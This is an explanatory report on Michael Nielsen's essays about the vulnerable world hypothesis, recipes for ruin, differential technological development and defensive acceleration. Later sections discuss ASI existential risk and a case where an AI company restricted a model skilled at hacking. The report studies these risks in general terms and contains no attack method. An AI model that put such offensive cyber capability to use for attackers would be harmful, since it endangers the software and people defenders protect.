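# Michael Nielsen on differential technological development and the vulnerable world hypothesis

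## What is the vulnerable world hypothesis, and why does Nielsen take it seriously?

The vulnerable world hypothesis (VWH) is the claim that technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless policing and global governance become much stronger than they are now. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, published it in 2019, giving an older worry a definition precise enough to debate. The mathematician John von Neumann asked in 1955 whether humanity could survive technology. In 1978 the astronomer Carl Sagan considered the idea that we see no alien civilizations because all of them destroy themselves, but called such despair "quite premature".

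Michael Nielsen is a physicist who helped to found quantum computing, co-wrote its standard textbook and later campaigned for open science. He now works at the Astera Institute. In *Brief remarks on some of my creative interests* (2023), he wrote that nearly all his work had been about speeding up science and technology, and that he had begun to question whether this was a good idea at all. He explores the same doubt in a series of essays. He published *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* in September 2023. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means a system that can rapidly learn to do nearly all intellectual tasks far better than an intelligent human. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* followed in December, and in January 2024 he published companion notes on differential technological development, the policy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up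 beneficial ones. He built on all of these in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), *ASI existential risk* (2025) and *Which Future?* (2026).

### Bostrom's hypothesis

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from a large urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white and some have been grey, but none has been black. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. In its loosest form, the vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one black ball.

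Bostrom states the hypothesis precisely in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). If technological development continues, it will at some point yield capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilization has by then moved far enough out of what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, which is more than a billion people, or a fall of over half in global GDP that lasts longer than a decade. He sets this threshold well short of extinction because he wants to know when the harm would outweigh reasonable objections to much stronger government, and for most people a catastrophe on that scale would outweigh them.

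The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is. States cannot watch and intercept people well enough to reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing something illegal, even if more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes it. States also have no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where vital national security interests are at stake. Motives also vary widely. Many people and states act for money, power or status, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it.

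The hypothesis is conditional and does not predict doom, because a world can leave the default condition. Bostrom thinks that intensive surveillance and preventive policing, combined with effective global governance, would protect a world against most vulnerabilities. He calls it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, and adds that nobody has good grounds for confidence that it is false.

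Bostrom illustrates a black ball by changing one fact of history. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. Turning the idea into a bomb took several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to make. Suppose it had taken only a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery, put together in the right way. Szilard would want to keep this secret, but he could not persuade his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, which would spread the secret. If the US government believed him, it could close the physics departments, but the physicists would then speculate about the reason for the ban, and scientists abroad would discover the method on their own. In Bostrom's optimistic version, after a few cities had been destroyed, governments might try to confiscate glass and batteries, using paid informers, raids on homes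 and executions on the spot. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can assemble a bomb any longer, but the knowledge would still be available to whoever rebuilds.

Bostrom concludes that humanity was lucky, and Nielsen adds a calculation that makes the luck look greater. One kilotonne of explosive yield is a little over 4 trillion joules. A kilowatt-hour of electricity is almost 4 million joules and costs perhaps 5 cents wholesale, so the same energy would cost around $50,000 as electricity. The American B83 bomb costs even less, at about $8,000 per kilotonne in 2023 dollars. The main obstacle to building nuclear weapons is therefore fissile material, which is hard to make and controlled by treaties, rather than the cost of energy. But the $8,000 figure is for a state with a whole nuclear industry, not for someone with a sheet of glass and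 a battery, as in Bostrom's thought experiment.

Nielsen treats easy nukes more as a model of the problem than as a forecast. In March 2024 he told the economist Tyler Cowen on the podcast Conversations with Tyler (*Michael Nielsen on Collaboration, Quantum Computing, and Civilization's Fragility*, 2024) that nuclear weapons do not threaten civilization directly, though they could destabilize it. He was more worried about biosafety and computer security.

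### Recipes for ruin and the friendly world

Nielsen fears what he calls a "recipe for ruin", a simple, cheap procedure that a small group with ordinary education and resources could follow, and that would do catastrophic damage to humanity. He developed the idea largely before he read Bostrom's paper, by imagining questions for an all-knowing oracle. One question is whether there is a recipe by which a bright teenager with $10,000 and a month to spare could build a device that destroys the world, without anyone growing suspicious. Whether such a recipe exists depends on physics and present-day tools, and is separate from whether a person or a machine could find it. People who scoff at the idea of godlike AI can therefore still consider whether a recipe exists.

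By 2025 Nielsen was treating the VWH as the claim that a recipe for ruin exists, meaning a cheap technology able to end humanity or kill, say, more than 90 per cent of people. Bostrom's original hypothesis is broader. His threshold is 15 per cent, and he includes dangers that need no cheap recipe, such as a weapon that gives an advantage to whichever state strikes first, or a profitable industrial process whose side effects nobody manages to regulate. Someone could therefore doubt that any recipe for ruin exists and still think the world is vulnerable in Bostrom's sense.

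Nielsen contrasts the VWH with the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that humanity is extremely unlikely to reach capabilities that make its own destruction nearly inevitable, even if governance stays as weak as it is. He made it stronger than a plain denial of the VWH so that it would be interesting in its own right and leave room for views in between. He is struck that most people hold it without ever having chosen it, as he did for most of his life. In practice, this belief means pursuing research aggressively and restricting only the applications that turn out to be harmful. A country bans leaded petrol, for example, but doesn't restrict the underlying chemistry. This approach made sense while even medium-scale destruction was very hard to bring about, but Nielsen thinks it needs defending after a century that produced nuclear weapons. He reports that some of the people he asks about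 recipes for ruin would rather not engage, and keep the default "without the bother of having to give a good argument for it".

Nielsen distrusts the default because dangerous possibilities have looked absurd until somebody understood them. In 1945 Admiral William Leahy, President Truman's chief of staff, told Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off, even though Leahy had taught physics and chemistry at the naval academy in Annapolis. Two lumps of inert metal, each light enough for one person to carry, do not look as if they could destroy a city.

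Nielsen then invents a planet that is far more dangerous than it looks. Its air is carbon dioxide and its sand is grains of magnesium. A thin layer of magnesium oxide, formed when the air held a little oxygen, keeps the grains inert. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary flames, so the inhabitants have never seen a fire and have no reason to imagine one. Their ignorance of chemistry is their main protection until a chemist among them makes some oxygen and an intense spark. The magnesium ignites through its coating and burns hot enough to break down the surrounding carbon dioxide, which releases more oxygen, and the fire spreads from grain to grain across the planet.

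Nielsen did no detailed calculations for this, only a few basic checks on how magnesium oxidizes and how it burns in carbon dioxide. He suggests that someone do the calculations and then the experiments. (His 2024 essay speaks of magnesium oxide sands, which must be a slip, since magnesium oxide is what remains after magnesium has burned.) Even if the chemistry holds, the example shows only that a world can be vulnerable without its inhabitants suspecting it. It gives no indication of how likely ours is to be such a world. The sketch also doesn't explain why lightning, which is an intense spark too, hasn't already set the planet on fire.

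### Chance, design and surroundings

People ask much the same question about Earth, often citing Ice-9, the fictional form of water in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*. Ice-9 is solid at room temperature and turns any liquid water it touches into more Ice-9, so a single crystal in the sea would freeze the oceans. The objection is that if such a crystal were possible, the water molecules moving around in the oceans for billions of years would have formed one by now.

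Nielsen accepts that the record of the oceans is good evidence that Ice-9 will not form by accident in the next thousand years. But it is very weak evidence about what somebody could design, because the number of possible arrangements grows exponentially with the number of parts. A structure of 300 parts, each of which can sit in either of two ways, has about 10^90 arrangements. That is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and random jostling over the whole age of the Earth would sample almost none of them. A chemist who understands water can use that knowledge to choose which arrangements to try instead of searching at random. Physicists built an atomic bomb less than seven years after the discovery of fission, although nature had never assembled one in four and a half billion years.

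The reply works well for intricate objects, but less well for the magnesium planet, where the trigger is crude enough to arise by chance. It also removes a reassurance without giving a positive reason for fear, since a space too large for chance to have searched may still contain nothing terrible. Nielsen says he does not mean that such designs are likely for either nuclear weapons or strange forms of water, but he points out that something comparable once arose in nature. About 2.4 billion years ago, some cyanobacteria evolved the modern form of photosynthesis, and the oxygen they released very likely poisoned much of the other life on Earth.

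Nielsen at first thought that the laws of physics, given the technology of the day, determined whether recipes for ruin exist. He came to think this was too simple. Whether a virus starts a pandemic depends on people's immune systems, which are shaped by biological history, past infections and vaccines. Weaponized smallpox could therefore be catastrophic for one population but containable in another. Fire would be far more dangerous in air with much more oxygen, and it is far less dangerous in a city with fire-retardant materials and a fire brigade. The order of invention also matters, since a missile shield does more good if it exists before several countries have deployed large missile forces.

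One of Nielsen's complaints about the urn is that a ball is black whatever surrounds it. He admits that his own term, "recipe for ruin", has the same fault, and that Bostrom's balls at least come in shades of grey. Bostrom's text is also more flexible than his image, because he says vulnerabilities open when a dangerous discovery arrives and close when an affordable defence does.

Nielsen calls a recipe for ruin dominant if it is extremely hard to defend against, no matter what other technologies exist. A cheap way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface would qualify, though he finds that implausible and doesn't worry about it. He finds self-replicating machines that consume their surroundings, the "grey goo" of science fiction, more plausible and nearly as hard to stop. The only protection against a dominant recipe is not to develop the branch of science that leads to it. He notes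 that if such recipes are easy to find, that would help explain why we see no sign of other civilizations.

### How good is the evidence?

Nielsen concedes that nobody can test the VWH in the usual way. A cheap invention that wiped out humanity would refute the Friendly World Hypothesis, but it would not show that the disaster had been nearly inevitable. The VWH also concerns every technology that could ever exist, in every combination. So we can only judge its plausibility from cases such as fire, nuclear weapons and pandemics, all of them hard to foresee.

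Nielsen opens his 2026 essay with another such case. In 1954 the designers of the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo expected a yield of 6 megatonnes and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would stay inert. The story is good evidence that excellent scientists can miss a deadly possibility in a system they built, but it is weak evidence that cheap and easy recipes exist, since it took a superpower to run the test, with 3,000 people on the diagnostics alone.

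His confidence has nonetheless grown. In November 2023 he wrote that such technologies "may be discovered". A year later he thought they were likely to be discovered under existing institutions, and by 2026 he thought this very likely, with ASI speeding up the search. He has not published the full argument for this view, and said in 2024 that doing so would mean conveying "an entire culture".

By that he means the habits of mind that come with scientific training. Physicists, chemists and biologists repeatedly see simple rules produce things nobody expected, from superfluids to chain reactions, and they come to respect how much undiscovered power matter may hold. He suspects that economists have little feeling for this, just as physicists often have poor intuitions about scarcity. This is a plausible explanation of why clever people disagree, but it rests on his conversations, not a survey,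 and it doesn't show whose training to trust. People who spend their careers among surprising discoveries may well overestimate how many surprises remain. Nielsen finds the situation unsatisfactory too, and he warns that many of the firmest believers in existential risk from ASI took their intuitions from science fiction.

He also thinks the subject resists argument. His September 2023 notes describe three "persuasion paradoxes" about existential risk from ASI:

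- The most direct way to prove the danger is to describe a working route to extinction in detail, and doing so creates the danger.
- A strong enough argument will lead people to change course, and so tends to prevent the disaster it predicts.
- Any route that a person can describe in detail today is one that needs no superhuman intelligence to find.

Only the point about superhuman intelligence is specific to ASI, so the other difficulties apply to the VWH too. The paradoxes explain why the case for the VWH stays vague, but they do not strengthen it. They would explain the vagueness of a false alarm equally well, which Nielsen more or less grants when he says that they hold whether the fears are well founded or "total baloney". They are also less strict than they sound. Szilard and Einstein took detailed claims about fissionable materials to President Roosevelt, and he acted. More recently,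 scientists who had been working towards mirror bacteria explained the danger in the journal *Science* and publicly gave up the work, without anyone having to build the organism first. Mirror bacteria are hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, and immune systems might fail to recognize them.

Nielsen raises a historical objection to his own view. Over the past four centuries, science has given individuals more and more power, yet interpersonal violence has fallen and life has become much safer. He cites the psychologist Steven Pinker's book on the decline of violence and grants that there is "obviously tension" between this record and his own picture. The usual explanation is that norms, empathy and institutions improved faster than weapons did, which he regards as one of the glories of civilization. He says that without ASI on the horizon, he would probably leave the problem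 to future generations.

The record of how often people harm one another gives limited comfort about the VWH, which concerns the worst that a very few people could do. Suppose a million people each had the means to cause a catastrophe, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of trying in a given year. The chance that at least one of them would try is about 63 per cent a year, even though the society would be very peaceful by any ordinary measure. People who would try do exist. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin nerve gas in the 1990s, had over 10,000 recruits, some of whom were working to bring about the apocalypse.

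The economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming able to do more damage. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a 2018 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson responded to an early version of Bostrom's paper. People kept warning, he wrote, that guns, bombs, poisons, germs and computer hacking were letting ever smaller groups do ever more damage, but he had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for any of them. He cited the writer Kevin Kelly's 2012 claim that a person working alone can kill no more people today than 2,000 years ago. He also cited Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, who had plotted an index of the lethality of weapons through history. The index rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but nuclear weapons were about as lethal per dollar as the AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found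 no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

Hanson's evidence challenges the weakest part of Nielsen's case. Nielsen's essays rely on a sketched curve in which the destructive power available to ordinary individuals rises over time, and he calls the curve heuristic because it isn't based on measurements. Still, data showing no rise would not settle the matter. In Bostrom's alternative 1933, the data would have shown no rise until the week somebody published a way to cause a nuclear explosion with glass and a battery. Hanson's evidence counts against a gradual increase in danger but has little bearing on a sudden one.

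Hanson also objects to arguing from extreme, unlikely scenarios. He fears that they make bad policy, just as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law, particularly when people collect only the scenarios that favour more government. A world state or a surveillance system could go catastrophically wrong too. Nielsen largely shares that fear, and calls Bostrom's remedy extreme.

### From a hypothesis to a problem

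In *Which Future?* Nielsen asks how vulnerable the world is instead of whether the VWH is true. The answer changes over time. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but could not have ended humanity. By 1960 they plausibly could, using a sizeable fraction of the world's resources. By 2026, he judges, bioengineering had plausibly put world-changing destruction within reach of smaller actors with far fewer resources. This is the closest he comes to the trend that Hanson asked for, though he gives only three dates and no figures. Figures could at least support or undermine this claim, which is not true of the original hypothesis.

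Nielsen now speaks of the "vulnerable world problem", the question of whether people can develop ideas and institutions that guide the exploration of technology so as to prevent civilization-scale catastrophe. This assumes that people can influence which technologies get invented. Nielsen argues that they can, because as technology advances, the possible designs multiply so fast that almost all of them will never be invented. Which ones appear, and therefore how vulnerable the world is, depends on what research a society funds, rewards and forbids. Some writers hold instead that technologies arrive in a more or less fixed order whatever anyone does, and Nielsen allows that this may be roughly right for early inventions such as fire and the wheel.

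The same reasoning also casts doubt on his own forecast. If the space is so vast that chance never found the recipe for ruin, scientists may miss it too, even if it exists. If he still expects someone to find it, it must be because he thinks that present institutions, helped by ASI, search widely and with little regard for what they might find. People can examine that claim about how research works without first settling what nature contains. Dominant recipes are the hard case, because no institution can do much once one is known. A society would have to recognize and avoid the branch of science that leads to one before exploring it.

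## Can technologies be sorted into defensive and dangerous ones?

If research decisions influence which technologies appear, a society needs a way to choose which to speed up and which to hold back. Bostrom proposes differential technological development (DTD), which people often summarise as working on defence before offence. Nielsen shares the aim but doubts that anyone can reliably sort technologies into defensive and dangerous ones.

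### Bostrom's two definitions

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, introduced the term "differential technological development" after arguing that bans have limited use. He thought people probably cannot stop a technology that is feasible and could make a lot of money. Imperfect regulation may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but a single breach could be fatal with destructive nanobots that copy themselves in the wild. People can, however, influence how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. He therefore proposed slowing the implementation of dangerous technologies and speeding up that of beneficial ones, above all those that "ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies". For example, vaccines, sensors and protective gear should come before biological weapons.

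In his 2019 paper on the vulnerable world, Bostrom wrote of slowing the development of dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce existential risks from nature or from other technologies. The change from "implementation" to "development" makes the policy more demanding. A country that knows how to build a weapon and chooses not to has slowed its implementation, but the knowledge still exists, and with a recipe for ruin the knowledge is most of the danger.

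Scientists often object that blocking research is futile because somebody else will do it. The online introduction *Differential technological development* quotes Bostrom's answer from his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that even if every feasible technology eventually arrives, it still matters when it arrives, who develops it and in what context. He also noticed that researchers almost never make the futility argument when a government offers to increase their funding.

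Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, finds the 2002 text too dismissive of bans. He compares them to the locks on his house, which wouldn't stop a determined burglar but are still worth having. He thinks public opposition has plausibly stopped or delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them expensive to develop, even without a legal ban. A technology's commercial potential can therefore change. Monopolies can also slow a technology's spread. The Dutch company ASML dominates the machines that print advanced computer chips, and the United States has used that position to restrict sales to China. Nielsen guesses that catching up with ASML could take well over a decade.

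The history of technology bans favours Nielsen on nuclear technology and Bostrom on recipes for ruin, which are by definition cheap and easy to hide. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg reviews attempts to restrict technologies. He finds that none of the bans he examined was completely effective, but that bans can work when the equipment is large, costly and visible, when few people want the product, or when a single body makes and enforces the decision. Governments banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before anyone had used them in battle. Bans tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor, as the US government found when it tried to limit the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s.

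Nielsen is more surprised that Bostrom's 2002 list of technologies worth promoting includes superintelligence. Bostrom reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers eventually, and that getting it early would help with other risks, because it could advise on policy and shorten the dangerous period between the invention of self-replicating nanomachines and the deployment of defences against them. Nielsen replies that if superintelligence helps attackers more than defenders, it makes matters worse. He suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as DTD, and he wonders whether the label depends on which danger people are discussing. In 2002 many worried publicly about nanotechnology and few about superintelligence, and by 2024 this had reversed.

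The same list includes surveillance, on the grounds that it makes regulation easier to enforce. Nielsen finds this striking because many people see surveillance as a tool of tyranny. He expects surveillance to increase risk by default.

### Five hard cases

Nielsen then gives five examples of technologies that are hard to classify. He has found that well-informed people often deny the difficulty, but some tell him a technology is obviously defensive and others that it is obviously offensive.

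A second-strike force is a nuclear arsenal that can survive an attack and retaliate. It is offensive because it can devastate another country, but also defensive because it is meant to deter anyone from using nuclear weapons. Whether it is better described as offensive or defensive depends on its owner's institutions, military doctrine and relations with rivals, and on how easily the owner could use the same weapons to strike first.

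Many analysts said that the missile shield Ronald Reagan proposed in the 1980s would upset the balance of deterrence, even though a system that destroys incoming weapons looks purely defensive. If the United States no longer feared retaliation, it would be more able to strike first, and the Soviet Union might do something rash in response.

Supporters of brain-computer interfaces hope the devices will amplify human thinking and put people on a more equal footing with future ASI. The same devices could let companies, governments or hackers influence a person's mind. Nielsen later added a more basic doubt about enhancing humans. In his view, the danger comes from the power that greater intelligence confers, whether that intelligence runs on silicon or in a brain, so an enhanced person could also look for a recipe for ruin.

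Vaccines protect people from disease, but a government can use one as a weapon by denying it to some group. An attacker could also vaccinate its own side and then release the pathogen. Nielsen mentions accounts of invaders who deliberately spread smallpox, relying on their existing immunity. He still thinks vaccines are clearly defensive on balance. In notes written six weeks earlier, he said more firmly that withholding a vaccine obviously does not make it offensive.

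The last case is geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, which some people see as a defence against global warming. The climate scientist Alan Robock warns that it might disrupt the Indian monsoon and so the food supply of a large population. Nielsen presents Bostrom as treating geoengineering as plainly dangerous, but in the sentence Nielsen quotes, Bostrom advised only against forms that would let random individuals make drastic changes to the climate on their own. That advice does not apply to a system that needs the cooperation of many states.

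Nielsen admits that some of this may look like nitpicking, but he considers it a major problem because funders increasingly pay for work labelled DTD. If the label is wrong, they could create the risks they want to reduce. He accepts that current technologies are often easy to judge, and that flame-retardant building materials and aircraft safety engineering, for example, plainly reduce risk. The long-run effects of new technologies are harder to judge, and Bostrom introduced the term DTD to help with those.

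Nielsen reaches two partial conclusions. The first is that he should look for other abstract categories that serve the same purpose with fewer faults. He reports some progress on this but doesn't describe it. The second is that people should use the label cautiously, regularly reassess whether a line of work deserves it, and get independent evaluations from diverse sources. He suggests prediction markets and historical studies of technologies whose consequences surprised people.

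Diverse evaluators help most if they pool their judgements before anyone acts. Sandberg describes the "unilateralist's curse", which arises when a single actor can impose a global effect, for example by starting a geoengineering programme. Suppose twenty governments each study a harmful scheme, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it beneficial. If their errors are independent and any of them can go ahead alone, the chance that at least one will do so is about 64 per cent. Sandberg points out that good projects benefit from the same effect, since a useful vaccine needs only one funder who sees its value. But for a disputed technology such as a missile shield, it is hard to tell whether a lone funder is right or mistaken.

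### Asking about one risk at a time

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, avoid some of this difficulty by asking a narrower question: how does one technology change a specific risk that comes from another? Sandberg is a co-author, and his chapter supplies many of the examples. They separate four categories:

- Risk-increasing technologies do gradual harm or could cause a catastrophe.
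- Safety technologies modify a risky technology to make it less harmful. Carbon capture does this for power stations, and coded locks do it for nuclear weapons.
- Defensive technologies reduce the harm without modifying its source. Sandberg's example is car safety, though airbags are part of the car, so the line between safety and defence is thin.
- Substitute technologies provide the same benefit with less risk, as clean energy does in place of fossil fuels.

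This settles the case of vaccines, except when an attacker immunizes its own side. A vaccine reduces the risk from its disease, and withholding it leaves the disease as dangerous as before. It partly settles the case of geoengineering, which can reduce the risk from warming but increase the risk to the monsoon. People still have to weigh these two risks, but they can see that clean energy reduces the risk from warming without adding to the risk to the monsoon.

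The other cases are unresolved. A missile shield counts as defensive only if it reduces the risk of nuclear war, which depends on how the other side reacts. A second-strike force doesn't fit any of the protective categories, because it works by threatening harm. The scheme does identify the coded locks as a part of the arsenal that almost everyone can support, though Sandberg notes that the US military resented them and may have set the codes to all zeros. Brain-computer interfaces are even harder to classify, because they have many uses and no single risk to measure them against. Sandberg himself says that DTD works less well for general-purpose technologies, and that people disagree about whether human enhancement is good at all.

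Nielsen thinks people can anticipate a technology's effects when the danger comes from its defining features, when it improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly. Physicists could tell that nuclear weapons would be far more destructive than chemical explosives because nuclear reactions release so much more energy. Engineers are now developing encryption that can withstand quantum computers before anyone has one powerful enough to break today's codes, which is a good example of differential technological development. But experts also fail to foresee some uses. In the 1960s Soviet military censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar, and American engineers used it to build stealth bombers.

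Sandbrink and colleagues describe their approach as one lens that can suggest options, not as a substitute for wider governance of innovation. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), drops the name DTD.

### Speeding up everything

Some economists might say that nobody needs to sort technologies. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) contains a simple model in which faster science favours defence even if most discoveries are offensive. Large organizations, which do the defending, have the latest capabilities, while dangerous small groups lag T years behind. If capabilities grow at a rate g each year, and shares s and o of them are protective and offensive, then:

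protective capabilities / offensive capabilities = (s/o) × (1 + g)^T

A higher growth rate, g, widens the gap between the large organizations and the small groups. With a 20-year lag, raising g from 2 to 4 per cent a year multiplies the ratio between them by about 1.5.

The model also covers the possibility that AI gives small groups a fraction x of the capabilities they would otherwise have to wait for. The ratio becomes (s/o) / [x + (1 − x)/(1 + g)^T], which still rises with g, but much less. If x is one half, the same increase in growth multiplies the ratio by only about 1.15, and the ratio can't exceed twice s/o however fast growth is.

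The result depends on measuring safety as a ratio. Both kinds of capability keep growing, and a society could have more defences per threat every year and still succumb to one threat it cannot stop. This matters more for recipes for ruin than for ordinary crime and war.

### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a more political version of DTD in his November 2023 essay "My techno-optimism", which Fortune (2023) presented as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin calls his philosophy d/acc, where "d" can stand for defence, decentralization, democracy or differential, and "acc" stands for acceleration. He thinks that technology has immense benefits and that delaying it is harmful, but that its direction matters as well as its speed.

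Buterin favours defence to protect freedom as well as to prevent catastrophe. He argues that where attack is difficult, people can be safe without giving a central authority much power, and free societies survive more easily. He cites Switzerland, where mountains made invasion hard while trade remained easy. His approach is therefore an alternative to the surveillance and global governance that Bostrom considers.

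Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, calls this "a terrific vision" but raises several problems. Buterin concedes that any classification of technologies will be imperfect, and Nielsen thinks it will be very tricky, since many nuclear powers describe their weapons as defensive. He suggests that asking whose interest a technology serves is often clearer, though even that can fail, because people who spread misinformation often sincerely believe they are helping. In a series of polls, Buterin's Twitter followers preferred delaying advanced AI by a decade to letting any single body monopolize it. Nielsen discounts these results because people who follow a cryptocurrency founder are likely to dislike central control.

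D/acc seems sensible to Nielsen if the world is friendly. His main objection is that in a vulnerable world it is a good start but does nothing to keep people from discovering a recipe for ruin that no defence can stop. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) similarly argues that defences against AI risks would have to work in every relevant domain and cover every weapon of mass destruction, which is a very strong requirement. It allows that defensive acceleration could still avoid some risks. These objections are reasons not to rely on defences alone, rather than reasons to stop building them.

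### Power and superintelligence

Bostrom called developments "neutral" for security if they help attackers and defenders equally. Nielsen replies that such developments still shift power towards the people who understand and build technology. Supporters of DTD assume that the way to solve the problems technology causes is more technology, and Nielsen thinks that in this respect they are very like the people who want almost no limits on technological progress.

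Buterin hopes that open-source brain-computer interfaces will let people keep up with AI without depending on a few companies. Nielsen is more pessimistic, and gives his web browser as an example. It is open source, so in principle he can change it, but in practice he has to accept what its makers give him, and most people have even less choice. This lack of control matters more as people rely more on technology, and he fears that they will end up as "techno-chattel to toolmakers", however kind the toolmakers are. A user might one day tell an ASI to rewrite the browser, but Nielsen expects that to restore only a little control, because few people can say exactly what they want from a complex system.

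This worry applies mainly to the half of DTD that speeds technologies up, since slowing a dangerous technology can limit what its makers do. But Sandberg expects speeding up to win support more easily than slowing down, because researchers welcome new funding and resist cuts. If he is right, governments will mostly adopt the half of DTD that shifts more power to technologists.

Nielsen nevertheless says he is coming to think it "at least plausible" that developing ASI and using it for DTD may be essential. He finds the prospect unsettling and gives little argument for it, though he suggests that someone might start a company for the purpose. Sandberg gives a fuller argument: a vulnerable world carries some risk every year, while the arrival of ASI is dangerous but could reduce many other risks if it goes well. A background risk of 0.2 per cent a year comes to about 18 per cent over a century.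 At that rate, waiting another year is worthwhile if the extra safety research lowers the danger of the transition by more than about 0.2 percentage points, though nobody knows the actual background risk or how much the research would help. Sandberg adds that even a superintelligence may be unable to handle some risks, and that its existence may create new ones.

### Coceleration and two possible worlds

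In December 2024 Nielsen introduced the word "coceleration" as a verb form of DTD. It means developing safety and capabilities together, provided that safety stays sufficient. A society that cocelerates has to ask whether protections against the misuse of brain-computer interfaces are keeping up, but it doesn't have to decide whether the interfaces themselves are defensive. This is an improvement for technologies with many uses, but it is still hard to judge whether safety is sufficient. Judging that for dangers nobody has discovered yet would take the same foresight that sorting requires.

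Coceleration also reflects a change in Nielsen's views. When he began thinking about AI safety in depth, his instinct was to slow down. Eighteen months later he was more sympathetic to going ahead, though only as an option to develop and compare with slowing down. He compares humanity to a motorcyclist approaching a chasm. Braking is the obvious response, but jumping may be the best chance if the motorcyclist is going fast enough and is close enough to the edge.

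Nielsen describes two broad choices. In a "posthuman" world, people build ASI and other new kinds of minds, gradually cede much of their power to them, and increasingly rely on them for safety. In a "precautionary" world, people slow down radically and limit destabilizing technologies such as ASI and synthetic biology, while trying to preserve freedom and abundance. Nielsen first favoured the precautionary world but now sees serious dangers in both. A precautionary world might stagnate and then fall into ruin anyway. His comparison is lopsided because he devotes a whole part of his essay to imagining the posthuman world and, as he admits, hardly describes the precautionary one. He adds that surprisingly few people have thought about the institutions a precautionary world would need.

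Nielsen would choose the posthuman world if he trusted the organizations building it to prioritize non-market safety, meaning safety that companies have no short-term commercial reason to provide. In 2024 he did not trust them to do this. For now he prefers projects that would be useful in either world, and he thinks these include many of the best short-term actions.

### Project Glasswing

A recent case shows how DTD can work without sorting technologies. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Anthropic gave the model to selected organizations so that they could secure their software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The works above predate this case, so applying their ideas to it is this report's interpretation.

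The AI model can serve either defence or attack, since anyone who finds a flaw in a program can repair it or exploit it. Anthropic therefore sorted the users rather than the technology, which follows Bostrom's 2002 advice to get defences in place before many others have the means of attack. In terms of the model of scientific growth, Anthropic was trying to keep x small for a while.

The head start was short. On 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model ("Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5", June 2026).

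Whether Project Glasswing reduced risk therefore depends on how many important flaws the chosen organizations fixed in the time they had, and on how well the later safeguards held. The project also illustrates Nielsen's worry about power, because Anthropic built the dangerous capability and then decided who counted as a defender. Organizations it left out might have had just as many flaws, but they had less time and weaker tools to fix them.

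## Why does Nielsen think that aligning AI systems is not enough?

Project Glasswing was one of many safety measures that companies have taken voluntarily. Nielsen has an account of which safety measures companies take and which they neglect. This account leads him to doubt that the safety work AI companies do most, making their systems controllable and well behaved, will be enough to protect against the dangers he fears.

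### The safety loop

Nielsen uses the term "safety loop" for the process by which a society notices a harm and corrects the technology or practice that caused it. The loop works fastest when customers suffer the harm themselves and can see where it came from. His example is the de Havilland Comet, the world's first commercial jet airliner, which entered service in 1952. Three Comets soon broke up in flight. Sales never recovered, and rival manufacturers studied the crashes and built safer aircraft. In his 2026 essay Nielsen blamed the Comet's square windows, but he added a correction that March after a reader told him this was a myth based on a misreading of the accident report. De Havilland did strengthen the cabin and its openings against metal fatigue, so the Comet still illustrates the safety loop.

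Airline deaths per passenger have fallen by a factor of about 50 in 50 years. Nielsen once asked the deputy head of safety at a major airline what single change he would make if he could make any. The man said he would turn the seats to face backwards, which is very slightly safer, but passengers hate it. Nielsen tells the story to show how strong the market demand for safety is in aviation. It also shows that this demand ends where customers would rather have something else.

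The loop worked once for refrigerators and then failed. Early models used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, so manufacturers switched to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). These were much safer in the kitchen but damaged the ozone layer, which scientists took decades to understand. Customers couldn't see the damage, and everyone shared it. Governments eventually addressed it through the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol. Nielsen points out that commerce still helped. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, had begun looking for substitutes more than a decade earlier and stood to profit from selling them, so after some hesitation it supported the change. He wonders whether every country would have ratified the treaties if DuPont had fought them.

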